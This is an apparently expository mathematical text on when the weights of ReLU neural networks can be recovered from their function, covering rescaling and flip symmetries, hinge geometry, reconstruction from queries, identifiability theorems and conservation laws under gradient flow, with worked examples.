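Every other 2–3–1 network with this function is a rescaled or reordered copy. Stock and Gribonval prove when an observer who sees the function only on a bounded set of inputs can recover the weights and biases of a network with one hidden layer, up to rescaling and reordering. This is possible if and only if no two hidden units have proportional incoming weights and biases, and no group of hidden units has products of outgoing and incoming weights that add up to zero.

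### Counting what the function fixes

The 2–3–1 network has six incoming weights, three hidden biases, three outgoing weights and an output bias, which makes 13 parameters. Each of the three hidden units has one free scale, which leaves 10 dimensions. The observer also measured 10 numbers: two for each of the three lines, three slope changes and one output bias. Choosing which side of each line is active adds no dimension because there are only eight possibilities.

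Functional dimension makes this count precise for any architecture. For a finite list of inputs, the rates at which each output changes with each parameter form a matrix, the Jacobian. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which small parameter changes affect the outputs. The functional dimension is the largest rank over all choices of parameters and inputs.

The rank can never exceed the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit has one free scale, and changing it doesn't change the output. Proving that some parameter setting reaches this limit is much harder. Grillo and Montúfar prove it for every fully connected ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers all have at least two units. Since each hidden unit also has one bias, the functional dimension of these architectures equals the number of weights plus the number of output biases.

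For the 2–3–1 network, this gives a maximum functional dimension of 9 + 1 = 10. A network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 128 units and 10 outputs has 134,794 parameters and a maximum functional dimension of 134,410. The difference is its 384 free scales, which are less than 0.3 per cent of the parameters. At particular parameter settings, the same network can have many more free directions.

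### Products along paths

In a deep network, it is harder to see which combinations of weights rescaling leaves unchanged. Stock and Gribonval give a list of products that have this property. They multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output, passing through one unit in each hidden layer. They also multiply each hidden bias by the weights along each path from its unit to an output. The list includes the output biases without multiplying them by anything.

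Rescaling a unit multiplies the factor before it on each path by λ and divides the factor after it by λ, so no product changes. The chain of two hidden units from the section on rescaling had two equivalent versions:

3·ReLU(2·ReLU(x + 1) − 3) = 0.3·ReLU(10·ReLU(2x + 2) − 30)

| Start of the path | Product, first version | Product, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 10 × 0.3 = 6 |
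| Bias of the first unit | 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 10 × 0.3 = 6 |
| Bias of the second unit | −3 × 3 = −9 | −30 × 0.3 = −9 |

The output is the sum of the path products over all paths on which every unit is active, with the product for each path from the input multiplied by the input's value. At x = 2 both units are active, so the output is 6 × 2 + 6 − 9 = 9. At x = 0 the second unit is off, and every path passes through it, so the output is 0. Rescaling does not change which units are active, so these activation patterns and the path products together describe the function without any free scales.

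Stock and Gribonval also prove a converse. If two settings have the same path products and their weights have the same signs, one is a rescaling of the other, provided every hidden unit has at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight. The sign condition is necessary. The units 3·ReLU(2x) and −3·ReLU(−2x) both have the path product 6, but the first is active for positive x and the second for negative x.

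The network with three hidden layers of 128 units has about 16.4 billion paths from input to output, but its path products can vary in only 134,410 independent directions. The path products are useful because the output on a given input is a linear function of them as long as the activation pattern stays the same. Whether a small parameter change can leave a given set of outputs unchanged is therefore largely a question of linear algebra.

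### How hinges bend in deeper networks

In a deep network, the hinges of the first hidden layer are still complete lines or planes, but those of later layers bend. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give a small example with two units in each of two hidden layers:

u₁ = ReLU(x₁), u₂ = ReLU(x₂)

y = ReLU(u₁ − u₂ − 1) + ReLU(−u₁ + 2u₂ + 2)

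The first layer's hinges are the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. The first unit of the second layer switches where u₁ − u₂ = 1. When x₂ is negative, u₂ is zero and the unit's hinge is the vertical half-line x₁ = 1. When x₂ is positive, its hinge is x₁ − x₂ = 1, which slopes to the right. The two pieces meet at (1, 0), where u₂ switches on.

We can work out the unit's incoming weights from the bend. The vertical piece is perpendicular to (1, 0) and the sloping piece to (1, −1). Only u₂ switches at the bend, and its incoming weights are (0, 1), so the perpendicular vector can change only by a multiple of (0, 1). Adding −1 times (0, 1) to (1, 0) gives (1, −1), so the weight from u₂ is −1 times the weight from u₁. If the weight from u₁ is 1, the bias must be −1 for the hinge to pass through (1, 0). As before, the overall scale is free.

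The slope change also varies along a bent hinge. It is 1 across the vertical piece and √2 across the sloping piece, because the weighted input rises faster where u₂ is active.

### Reconstructing a network by querying it

In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) use this geometry to reconstruct networks. They prove that, except for a zero-volume set of networks, a hinge bends exactly where it crosses the hinge of a unit in an earlier layer. If two hinges cross and neither bends, their units are in the same layer. They use the bends to recover both the arrangement of units in layers and the weights between them.

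The theorem has two main conditions. First, every change in the activation pattern must change the linear function that the network computes. This fails if a whole layer is off for some inputs, because the hinges of earlier layers then have no effect on the output there. Second, the hinges of any two connected units must cross. The example above fails this condition because both hinges of the second layer lie where x₁ is at least 1 and so never meet the line x₁ = 0.

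Their algorithm needs only query access to the network. It searches along long random lines for points where the function's slope changes and fits a plane to the hinge around each one. If the same plane is still a hinge far from that point, it comes from a unit in the first layer. The algorithm then follows the remaining hinges to where they cross known ones and measures how they bend there.

Rolnick and Körding tested their method for recovering a network's weights from its outputs on untrained networks and on networks trained to recognise digits or to memorise 1,000 random points. It recovered the first layer of networks with two or more hidden layers to high precision. In networks with two hidden layers, the first of which had ten units, it also recovered most of the second layer, but sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights. The networks were small and their outputs were exact.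 A network's owner could defeat the method by adding noise to the outputs.

### Uniqueness theorems and their conditions

Similar theorems for tanh networks are much older. Grillo and Montúfar recount that in 1992 Héctor Sussmann gave conditions under which a minimal sigmoidal network, one that no smaller network can replace, has unique parameters. Fefferman's 1994 theorem shows that the function of a deep tanh network also determines its architecture. Such proofs use the poles of tanh in roughly the way that proofs for ReLU networks use hinges.

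Theorems about ReLU networks differ in the alternatives they rule out. Proving that a setting is unique among all settings of an architecture is harder than proving that it is unique among generic settings, which avoid certain exact coincidences, such as three hinges through one point in the plane. Uniqueness within a more restricted class is weaker still. Grillo and Montúfar point out that Rolnick and Körding's theorem is of this last kind, because it compares only networks whose hinges all meet its conditions. A network that does not meet them could still compute the same function.

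Phuong and Lampert went further in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (2020). They considered architectures in which no layer is wider than the one before and the input and hidden layers have at least two units. They proved that each such architecture has some settings that are unique among generic settings, even if the observer sees the function only on an open set of inputs.

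Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give conditions that one can check for a particular network and a particular set of inputs:

- In each hidden layer, the units' incoming weight vectors are linearly independent, so the layer has no more units than the one before it.
- Each unit's hinge passes through the interior of the set of values that its layer receives.
- Wherever a unit switches, the layers after it respond to its output.
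- The hinges of later layers never combine to form a complete straight hinge, which an observer could mistake for one from the current layer.

They prove that if two networks with the same layer widths both meet these conditions and agree on the chosen inputs, one is a rescaled and reordered copy of the other. The two networks therefore agree on all inputs. The proof identifies the first layer from its straight hinges, then treats the remaining layers as a smaller network and repeats the argument. Their example meets all four conditions even though not all its hinges cross.

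In May 2026, Grillo and Montúfar proved that every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two units in its input layer and in each hidden layer has a nonempty open set of identifiable parameter settings. A setting is identifiable if every other setting that computes the same function can be reached from it by permuting and rescaling hidden units. This was the first result of its kind to cover nearly all architectures.

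| Theorem | Widths of the layers | Inputs on which the function is known | Unique among |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolnick and Körding | Any, if the hinges meet the conditions | All | Networks that meet the same conditions |
| Phuong and Lampert | Non-increasing, at least 2 before the output | An open set | Generic settings |
| Bona-Pellissier and colleagues | Non-increasing | A set with an interior | Settings that meet the same four conditions |
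| Grillo and Montúfar | At least 2 before the output | All | All settings of the architecture |

### How the 2026 proof works

The proof begins by constructing a suitable network one layer at a time. Within a chosen region, the first layer's hinges are almost parallel and do not cross. The second layer's hinges all lie close to a single bent surface that crosses every first-layer hinge. The construction then moves to a smaller region, where the layers built so far act linearly, and adds the next layer in the same way.

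Every layer has at least one active unit on each input in the original region, so no layer hides the hinges of earlier ones. According to Grillo and Montúfar, a 2023 construction by Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick did not guarantee this, so later layers could hide crossings needed for the argument. Small changes to the parameters preserve all the required properties, so they hold throughout an open set of parameters.

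Rolnick and Körding's reconstruction works on this set. It also works for any other generic setting that computes the same function, because Grillo and Montúfar show that the function determines how the hinges of a generic setting are arranged. Where hinges from two layers cross and all four pieces are visible, the hinge that continues straight belongs to the earlier layer. Any other generic setting with the same function must therefore have the same crossings between the same layers.

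The only remaining ambiguity is the side on which each unit in the last hidden layer is active. Turning some of these units around would add linear terms to the output, as in the 2–3–1 example. In a generic network these terms cannot cancel, so the function fixes all the sides.

The last step deals with non-generic settings, which each satisfy at least one of a finite list of polynomial equations. These settings therefore form a set of lower dimension, and so do the functions they compute. The functions from the constructed set have the full dimension, the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, so non-generic settings cannot compute all of them. If we remove from the constructed set the settings whose functions non-generic settings can also compute, an open set of parameters remains, and every setting in it is identifiable.

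The argument fails if a hidden layer has only one unit. Every later layer then depends on the input only through that unit's output, a single number. The hinges of later units are sets on which this number is constant, so two such hinges cannot cross. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with such a layer have no identifiable settings.

### What an open set does not guarantee

An open set contains a small ball around each of its points, so it has positive volume. The 2026 theorem gives no estimate of this volume and does not imply that training leads to the identifiable set. The word "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures, not to parameter settings. The same paper proves that many architectures also have an open set of settings with equivalents that rescaling and reordering cannot produce, even though no smaller network computes the same function.

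Concluding that a particular trained network is identifiable requires examining its weights. The conditions in these theorems are sufficient but not always necessary, so a network that fails them may still be identifiable. Rolnick and Körding's experiments include trained networks, but the weights their algorithm missed could be ambiguous or merely difficult for it to find.

### Local identifiability and finite samples

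The theorems in the table concern global identifiability, which rules out equivalent settings anywhere among the parameter settings compared. Local identifiability rules them out only in a small neighbourhood, apart from rescalings. A network can be locally but not globally identifiable if turning several units around at once preserves its function, because no small parameter change can turn those units around.

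Both notions also depend on which inputs the observer sees. For a network with n inputs and one hidden layer of m units, Stock and Gribonval prove that (n + 1)(m + 1) well-chosen inputs are enough for local identifiability. This requires that every unit has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights and that no two units have proportional incoming weights and biases. For the 2–3–1 network, 12 inputs are enough. Which inputs work may depend on the network, so the result does not give an observer a fixed list to query. Stock and Gribonval left open whether a finite number of inputs is also enough for global identifiability, and Grillo and Montúfar still list identifiability from finite data as an open question.

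In practice, the inputs are often a given dataset, which may not be rich enough to identify the network's parameters. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022) developed two tests for this in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*. Both compute the rank of a matrix using the same derivative calculations as training. One tests a necessary condition for local identifiability, and the other tests a sufficient condition. If the necessary condition fails, global identifiability from that dataset is also ruled out.

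In the ReLU networks that Lanzillotta and Hofmann examined, rescaling accounted for only a small part of the freedom that a real dataset left in the parameters. Such a network could still be identifiable from its function on all inputs, since inputs outside the dataset could distinguish parameter settings that give the same outputs on it.

Identifiability also assumes that the network's outputs are known exactly. In their 2023 paper, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues describe an earlier proof that two functions can be close without having close parameters. For any architecture with at least three units in the first hidden layer, there are networks whose functions come arbitrarily close to zero while the parameters of every equivalent network grow without limit, even though zero weights and biases produce the zero function exactly. A tiny error in the measured function can therefore correspond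 to a very large difference in the weights, even after allowing for rescaling and reordering.

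## Freedoms in ReLU networks beyond rescaling and reordering

Rescaling and reordering are the only suitably smooth changes that preserve a ReLU network's function at every parameter setting, so any further freedom exists only at some settings. Some of these freedoms require the weights to satisfy an exact equation, so almost any small change to the weights removes the freedom. Others only require certain weights to be positive or negative, so they exist throughout whole regions of parameter space.

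### Dead, duplicate and always-active units

A ReLU unit is dead if its weighted input plus bias is never positive. If the network's inputs can be any real numbers, a first-layer unit is dead only if its incoming weights are all zero and its bias is not positive. Units in later layers receive the outputs of other ReLU units, which are never negative, so a unit there is dead whenever its incoming weights and bias are all negative. Its outgoing weights can then take any value, and its incoming weights and bias can change freely as long as they stay negative. A dead unit with 128 incoming and 10 outgoing weights therefore has 139 free parameters, whereas an ordinary unit has one free scale.

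Two units are duplicates if the incoming weights and bias of one are a positive multiple of the other's. For example,

2·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(2x − 2) = 8·ReLU(x − 1).

Any outgoing weights a₁ and a₂ that satisfy a₁ + 2a₂ = 8 give the same function. For example, 100 and −46 can replace 2 and 3, although they look like two strong opposing effects.

Duplicates also let us reorder units gradually. Suppose a layer has a spare unit whose outgoing weights are zero. We can give it the incoming weights and bias of another unit, then transfer that unit's outgoing weights to it little by little. The other unit is now the spare one. Three such moves swap two units without changing the function at any point, whatever the activation function is. A spare unit therefore joins the separate sheets of the fibre for different unit orders. Farrugia-Roberts proved a stronger result for tanh networks with one input,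 one output and one hidden layer. If such a network has a redundant unit, a path of straight segments connects any two equivalent parameter settings, even if they differ by sign flips. Seven segments are enough if half as many units could compute the function.

A unit in a later layer is always active if its weights and bias are all positive. Such units act linearly, so we can mix them. If u₁ and u₂ are outputs of earlier ReLU units, then

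4·ReLU(2u₁ + u₂ + 1) − ReLU(u₁ + 3u₂ + 2) = 4·ReLU(3u₁ + 4u₂ + 3) − 5·ReLU(u₁ + 3u₂ + 2),

because both sides equal 7u₁ + u₂ + 2. We have added the second unit's weights and bias to the first unit's, and changed the second unit's outgoing weight from −1 to −5 to compensate. In general, let the rows of a matrix A hold the incoming weights and biases of k always-active units, and let C hold their outgoing weights. We can replace A by BA and C by CB⁻¹ for any invertible matrix B that keeps all entries of BA positive. This gives k² free numbers, of which k are ordinary rescalings. Shifting the units' biases into the next layer adds another k.

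Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu describe this mixing in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* (2020). They also show that two always-active units cannot always merge into one. For example, two units that output u₁ and u₂, with outgoing weights 1 and −1, contribute u₁ − u₂, which can be positive for some inputs and negative for others. A single ReLU unit can only contribute values of one sign.

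In a small network trained on MNIST digits, Petzka and colleagues found that about half of each unit's incoming weights were negative. If signs were independent and equally likely, the chance that a unit with 128 incoming weights had only positive ones would be about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. But a unit with a negative weight or bias can still always be active if the earlier layers never produce outputs that would switch it off.

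### Flipping a ReLU unit

Flipping the signs of a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias makes it active on the other side of its hinge. As noted earlier, a single flip changes the function, because for any weighted input u

ReLU(−u) = ReLU(u) − u.

Flipping the sign of a ReLU unit's input u changes its output by a linear term, because ReLU(−u) = ReLU(u) − u. Both sides are 0 for positive u and −u for negative u. If the unit's outgoing weight is a, the flip leaves a linear remainder of a·u, but the remainders of several flips can cancel.

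The hat function is a simple example. It is zero up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0, falls back to zero at x = 1 and stays there:

ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

The hat is symmetric about zero, so replacing x by −x gives another network with the same function:

ReLU(−x + 1) − 2·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−x − 1).

The network ReLU(x + 1) − 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) computes the same function as its mirror image, ReLU(−x − 1) − 2ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−x + 1). All incoming weights are 1 in the original and −1 in the mirror image. Rescaling cannot change a weight's sign and reordering only moves weights around, so they cannot turn one network into the other. Flipping the sign of all three units' inputs does, because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z) and the leftover linear terms add up to (x + 1) − 2x + (x − 1) = 0. At x = 5, the original units output 6, 5 and 4, which give 6 − 10 + 4 = 0 in the weighted sum, while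 the mirrored units all output 0. Neither network has a redundant unit, since the function has three hinges and each unit provides only one.

More generally, we can flip a group of units if their incoming weight vectors, each multiplied by its unit's outgoing weight, add up to zero. With several outputs, this must hold for each. The remainders then add up to a constant, which the output bias absorbs. Stock and Gribonval's uniqueness condition in the previous section rules out exactly such groups, as does a similar theorem by Petzka and colleagues.

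Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, shows that flips are the only other symmetry after the removal of redundant units. One example has two inputs:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6 = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10.

The weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) add up to zero. The hidden biases add up to −4, so the output bias changes from −6 to −10. The three hinges are ordinary lines that cross in pairs, so the ambiguity can't be seen from their arrangement. The example contradicts a lemma in a 2023 paper by Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, because the network meets the geometric conditions that were supposed to guarantee uniqueness.

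A network with one hidden layer meets the cancellation condition only by coincidence, unless it has spare units. Two ReLU units can together compute any linear function, so if the network has a single output, two spare units can cancel the remainder from any group of flips.

The hat example also works for GELU and SiLU, because flipping a unit leaves the same remainder as it does for ReLU. For a leaky ReLU with slope μ on the negative side, the remainder is (1 + μ)·a·u, so the same groups of units can be flipped.

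### An equivalence test for one hidden layer

Theiss and colleagues turn these observations into a test. They split a ReLU into a part that bends and a part that is linear:

ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2.

The bending part is the same whichever side the unit is active on. For each network, the test computes two kinds of quantity:

- For each hinge, the total strength of the bend. Multiply each unit's outgoing weights by the length of the vector formed by its incoming weights and bias, and add the results for all units with that hinge. The total is zero if no unit has that hinge.
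- The linear remainder. Multiply each unit's weighted input by its outgoing weights, add the results for all units with a hinge, and halve the sum. Then add the constant contributions of units whose incoming weights are all zero, as well as the output bias if there is one.

Two networks are symmetry-equivalent if a finite sequence of function-preserving changes connects them, including rescaling, reordering, flipping, and adding or removing redundant units. Theiss and colleagues proved that two ReLU networks with one hidden layer, possibly of different widths, are symmetry-equivalent if and only if all these quantities are the same for both.

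| Quantity | Hat network | All three units flipped | Only the middle unit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total at x = −1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Total at x = 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Total at x = 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Linear remainder | 0 | 0 | 2x |

The network in the last column computes the hat plus 2x. Its bends match, so only the linear remainder reveals the difference.

Bends at different hinges cannot cancel each other, and a linear function cannot cancel a bend, so any two of these networks that compute the same function pass the test. The list of changes is therefore complete for networks with one hidden layer.

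### Hinges that a later layer hides

Networks with two hidden layers have freedoms that no single layer has. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, where the third layer is the output, analyse one that arises when the second hidden layer is off around a first-layer hinge. Consider

y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1).

The outer unit is on only if x₁ is greater than 1, so the hinge at x₁ = 0 leaves no bend in the output. We can raise the first unit's bias by 4 and lower the outer bias by 4:

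y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + 4) − ReLU(x₂) − 5).

Both networks output 1 at (3, 1). At (−2, 0), the first unit outputs 0 in the original network and 2 in the new one, but the outer unit is off in both. This shift preserves the function on every input, even though the first unit is not always active.

A second-layer unit hides a first-layer unit's hinge if its weight from that unit is positive and its other weights and its bias are zero or negative. If every second-layer unit hides the same hinge, we can add t to the first-layer unit's bias and subtract t times the corresponding weight from each second-layer bias. This preserves the function as long as no second-layer bias becomes positive. In the example, this allows any t ≥ −1.

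If the second hidden layer has only one unit, the other first-layer units can also flip:

y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − 1).

The unit with the hidden hinge has absorbed the remainder, so its hinge is now the line x₁ = x₂. At (5, 2), this network and the original both output 2. In a generic network with two or more second-layer units, such flips do not preserve the function. Each of those units produces a visible bend parallel to the hidden hinge, and together these bends determine its direction.

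### Complete fibres for bottleneck networks

Gegenfurtner and colleagues proved that there are no other freedoms in generic bottleneck networks with two hidden layers. In a bottleneck network, the first hidden layer has no more units than the network has inputs, so its outputs can take every combination of non-negative values. If the first layer also has at least two units, the signs of the second layer's weights and biases determine whether a generic setting is identifiable. It fails to be identifiable in exactly three cases:

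| Signs in the second hidden layer | Extra freedom |
|---|---|
| A unit's weights and bias are all negative | The unit is dead |
| A unit's weights and bias are all positive | The unit is always active, so its bias can shift |
| Every unit has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, and all other weights and biases are negative | The first-layer unit's hinge is hidden and can move |

Always-active units can also compensate for the remainders when other second-layer units flip. If there are as many always-active units as first-layer units, and at least that many outputs, the other second-layer units can be active on either side of their hinges in any combination. If there are fewer always-active units than either first-layer units or outputs, no flips are possible.

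Unlike the existence theorem in the previous section, the sign criterion lets us compute how common identifiable settings are. Every pattern of signs takes up the same share of a ball centred on zero in parameter space. With two units in each hidden layer, each second-layer unit has two weights and a bias, which gives eight sign patterns. Six of these mix positive and negative signs, so both units have mixed signs in 36 of the 64 combinations. Two of the 36 hide a hinge, so 34 of the 64, or 53 per cent of the ball, are identifiable. With ten units in each hidden layer, the share is 99 per cent. These figures apply to weights with random signs, which training does not necessarily produce.

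The complete description also leads to a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two generic settings of a bottleneck network compute the same function. Gegenfurtner and colleagues expect the problem to be much harder for networks with wider first layers, because the number of activation patterns to check could grow exponentially.

Deeper networks raise another difficulty. There are networks with three hidden layers in which each pair of adjacent hidden layers is identifiable on its own, but the three together are not. The following example illustrates how this can happen. Let u₁ and u₂ be the outputs of the first layer, and let the next two layers compute

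v₁ = ReLU(u₁ − ½u₂ + 1), v₂ = ReLU(−½u₁ + u₂ + 1)

and ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 1).

The signs in each of these layers pass the test in the table. The first layer's outputs, u₁ and u₂, are never negative, so v₁ + v₂ is always at least 2 and the last unit is always active. We can therefore lower its bias from −1 to −2 and raise the output bias to compensate. If u₁ and u₂ could be negative, v₁ and v₂ could both be zero, and the last unit would switch off. Looking at two layers at a time misses this freedom because it leaves out the restriction that the first layer places on the third layer's inputs.

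### Minimal networks with extra freedom

In tanh networks with one hidden layer, if the parameters can vary continuously without changing the function, then a smaller network can compute the same function. Grillo and Montúfar show that this does not hold for deep ReLU networks. They consider networks with at least two hidden layers, at least four units in the last hidden layer and at least two in every other layer, including the input and output. Two units in the last hidden layer have only positive weights and biases, so they are always active, while the others produce bends.

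Mixing the two always-active units gives two free dimensions beyond rescaling. Shifting their biases into the output biases gives two more, which Grillo and Montúfar do not count. A single always-active unit generally cannot replace the two, because it would change all outputs in fixed proportions, while two units can make different outputs depend on different combinations of inputs. Small parameter changes keep the positive weights positive, so an open set of parameter settings has this freedom, even though no smaller network of the same depth computes the same functions.

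The same architectures also have identifiable parameter settings, so knowing a ReLU network's architecture and that none of its units is redundant is not enough to tell whether its parameters are identifiable. For networks with polynomial activation functions, by contrast, if one generic setting is identifiable, all generic settings are.

At non-generic settings, even the layer that produces a bend can be ambiguous. Grillo and Montúfar give an example that includes these two networks:

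−ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1) + ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 2·ReLU(x₂) − 1)

−ReLU(ReLU(x₂ + 1) − ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂ + 1) − 1)

Both networks compute the same function, which bends along three rays that start at (1, 0). The ray along x₂ = 0 comes from the first layer in the upper one and from the second layer in the lower one.

### Networks of different depth

Equivalent networks can also differ in their number of layers. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example

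ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

The network on the left has two hidden layers of one unit each, and the one on the right has one hidden layer of two units. Both compute the clipped ReLU from the section on shifting.

Zhang and Bölcskei cover all such cases by translating networks into formulas of Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1. "Not x" is 1 − x, "x or y" is min(1, x + y), and "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1). They prove that two non-degenerate ReLU networks agree on all inputs between 0 and 1 if and only if finitely many applications of the logic's axioms turn one network's formula into the other's. Rational and real weights require additional axioms for division and scaling.

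One axiom equates "(x and not y) or y" with "(y and not x) or x". In terms of ReLUs this is

ReLU(x − y) + y = ReLU(y − x) + x,

which is the flip identity with u = x − y. The theorem covers networks of any depth, but it does not guarantee a short derivation, so it does not replace the fast test for bottleneck networks.

### Nearly equivalent networks

A freedom that requires an exact equation can still matter when the equation almost holds. If we change the middle outgoing weight of the hat network from −2 to −2.01, the remainders from flipping all three units add up to −0.01x. The flipped network is then no longer equivalent to the unflipped one, but their outputs differ by at most 0.01 for x between −1 and 1. Every three-unit network that computes the same function as the flipped one has only negative incoming weights, so no small change to the unflipped network's weights can produce one.

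This is an instance of the problem from the end of the previous section, that close functions need not have close parameters. Elbrächter, Berner and Grohs studied it in 2019 under the name of inverse stability. A narrow, steep hat gives a more extreme case:

100·ReLU(x + 0.0001) − 200·ReLU(x) + 100·ReLU(x − 0.0001).

The function is never greater than 0.01. In a network with three hidden units, each unit must produce one of the spike's three hinges, and the slope changes by −200 at the middle hinge. The sizes of the incoming and outgoing weights of the unit that produces this hinge must therefore multiply to 200, so at least one of them is 14.1 or more. Every three-unit network that computes this spike is more than 14 away in parameter space from the all-zero network. Making the spike lower and steeper increases this distance without limit. Comparing slopes as well as outputs would distinguish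 the spike from the zero function here, since the spike has a slope of 100.

The distance depends on the starting point, because the zero function also has settings with zero incoming weights and very large outgoing weights, and some rescaled versions of the spike are close to these.

### Searching for symmetries numerically

Proofs of the kind above exist for only a few architectures. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, instead train a neural network to transform another network's parameters without changing its loss on a batch of data. The training objective penalises first-order changes in the loss, as well as any difference between applying two transformations in a row and applying their combination. The method found symmetries in several architectures, including pretrained transformers.

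Many symmetries beyond rescaling and reordering depend on the data. Zhao and colleagues describe an explicit family of them for a network with one hidden layer that has more hidden units than the batch has examples. We first choose as many hidden units as there are examples, making sure their outputs on the batch form an invertible matrix. We can then change all the other units' weights and restore the original outputs by solving for the chosen units' outgoing weights. With 100 hidden units without biases, 20 examples, 10 inputs and one output, 880 of the 1,100 weights can vary freely. The network's outputs stay the same on those 20 examples but can change on any other input.

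Zhao and colleagues also proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, an output-preserving transformation breaks down into steps that each change only *n* + 1 units, where *n* is the number of examples. The search can therefore work on small parts of a large network. The transformations it learns are approximate, because training makes the penalties small but not exactly zero. A search that finds nothing does not rule out further symmetries, because it covers only transformations of a form chosen in advance.

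## How training and regularisation choose among equivalent networks

A network's function does not determine the scale of each ReLU unit. After training, the sizes of the weights depend on the random initial weights, the training method and any penalty for large weights.

### A difference that gradient flow keeps constant

Training reduces the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent does this by moving the parameters in small steps against the gradient, the vector of the loss's rates of change with respect to each parameter. Gradient flow is the idealised version with infinitely small steps.

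Take a ReLU unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights a. Rescaling preserves the function, so the loss L(λw, λb, a/λ) is the same for every positive λ. Its derivative with respect to λ is therefore zero, which at λ = 1 means

w·∂L/∂w + b·∂L/∂b − a·∂L/∂a = 0.

Under gradient flow, each parameter changes at minus the rate in the gradient, so

d/dt (‖w‖² + b² − ‖a‖²) = −2(w·∂L/∂w + b·∂L/∂b − a·∂L/∂a) = 0.

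The squared size of the incoming weights and bias, minus that of the outgoing weights, stays at its initial value during training, whatever the data. Zhao and colleagues credit this result to a 2018 paper by Du and co-authors.

The unit with incoming weights (2, −1), bias 1 and outgoing weight 3 has a squared incoming size, including the bias, of 6 and a squared outgoing size of 9, a difference of −3. The equivalent unit with incoming weights (8, −4), bias 4 and outgoing weight 0.75 has a difference of 95.4. If training preserves these differences and brings the product of the incoming and outgoing sizes to 10 in both cases, the first unit ends with sizes of 2.93 and 3.41, and the second with 9.82 and 1.02. The initial difference determines how the product, which is set by the learned function, is split between the incoming and outgoing sizes.

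For an activation function of degree p, the same derivation gives the conserved quantity ‖w‖² + b² − p‖a‖². Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) prove in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that deep networks with power activations have no other independent conserved quantities near a generic parameter setting. The proof requires that, apart from rescaling and reordering, only finitely many settings compute the same function.

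Shifts can also have conserved quantities. If a network ends in a softmax, adding the same vector to every logit's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged. The gradients with respect to these weight vectors therefore add up to zero, so the sum of the vectors stays constant. The sum of the logits' biases stays constant for the same reason. For example, three logit biases that start at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 may end at −1, 0.6 and 1, which still add up to 0.6.

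### Symmetries without a conservation law

In physics, Noether's theorem links each continuous symmetry of a suitable system to a conserved quantity. Nguyen and Montúfar show that under gradient flow, however, a symmetry gives a conservation law only if the direction in which it moves the parameters is the gradient of some function. Rescaling meets this condition, because its direction (w, b, −a) is the gradient of ½(‖w‖² + b² − ‖a‖²). A rotation does not, because it moves the point (x, y) in the direction (y, −x), which is not the gradient of any function.

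This matters for always-active ReLU units, which we can mix by any invertible matrix close to the identity. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that such units have extra conserved quantities. For two of them, with subscripts 1 and 2, the new one is

w₁·w₂ + b₁b₂ − a₁·a₂.

Two units thus have four mixing directions but only three conserved quantities, two of which come from ordinary rescaling. The third is conserved only while the signs of the parameters keep both units always active.

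Moving a hidden hinge gives no conserved quantity, as Gegenfurtner and colleagues also prove. Suppose we can add t to a unit's bias b and subtract a·t from the next bias c without changing the loss. Then, under gradient flow, b changes a times as fast as c. If a were fixed, b − a·c would be constant. But a also changes during training, so the total change in b depends on when c changed.

Attention heads have a similar gap between conserved quantities and free parameters. With plain attention and no biases, gradient flow conserves the symmetric matrix W_Q W_Qᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ for each head. If the queries and keys have 64 dimensions, this matrix contains 2,080 independent numbers, whereas the head's query–key reparametrisation has 4,096 free parameters. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that these matrices account for all the conserved quantities near settings with full-rank matrices and distinct score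 matrices. They also cover heads that share keys and values.

### Finite steps, momentum and Adam

Real training takes steps of finite size. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent adds

η²(‖g_in‖² − ‖g_out‖²)

to the difference for a ReLU unit, where g_in and g_out are the gradients with respect to its incoming and outgoing parameters. The drift is small for small η, but it need not average out. Consider an active unit with one incoming weight w, one outgoing weight a and no bias, and let δ be the rate at which the loss changes with the product aw. The gradients are then aδ and wδ, so each step multiplies the imbalance w² − a² by 1 − η²δ². If ηδ stayed at 0.1, the imbalance would fall by 63 per cent in 100 steps. At 0.01 it would fall by only 1 per cent.

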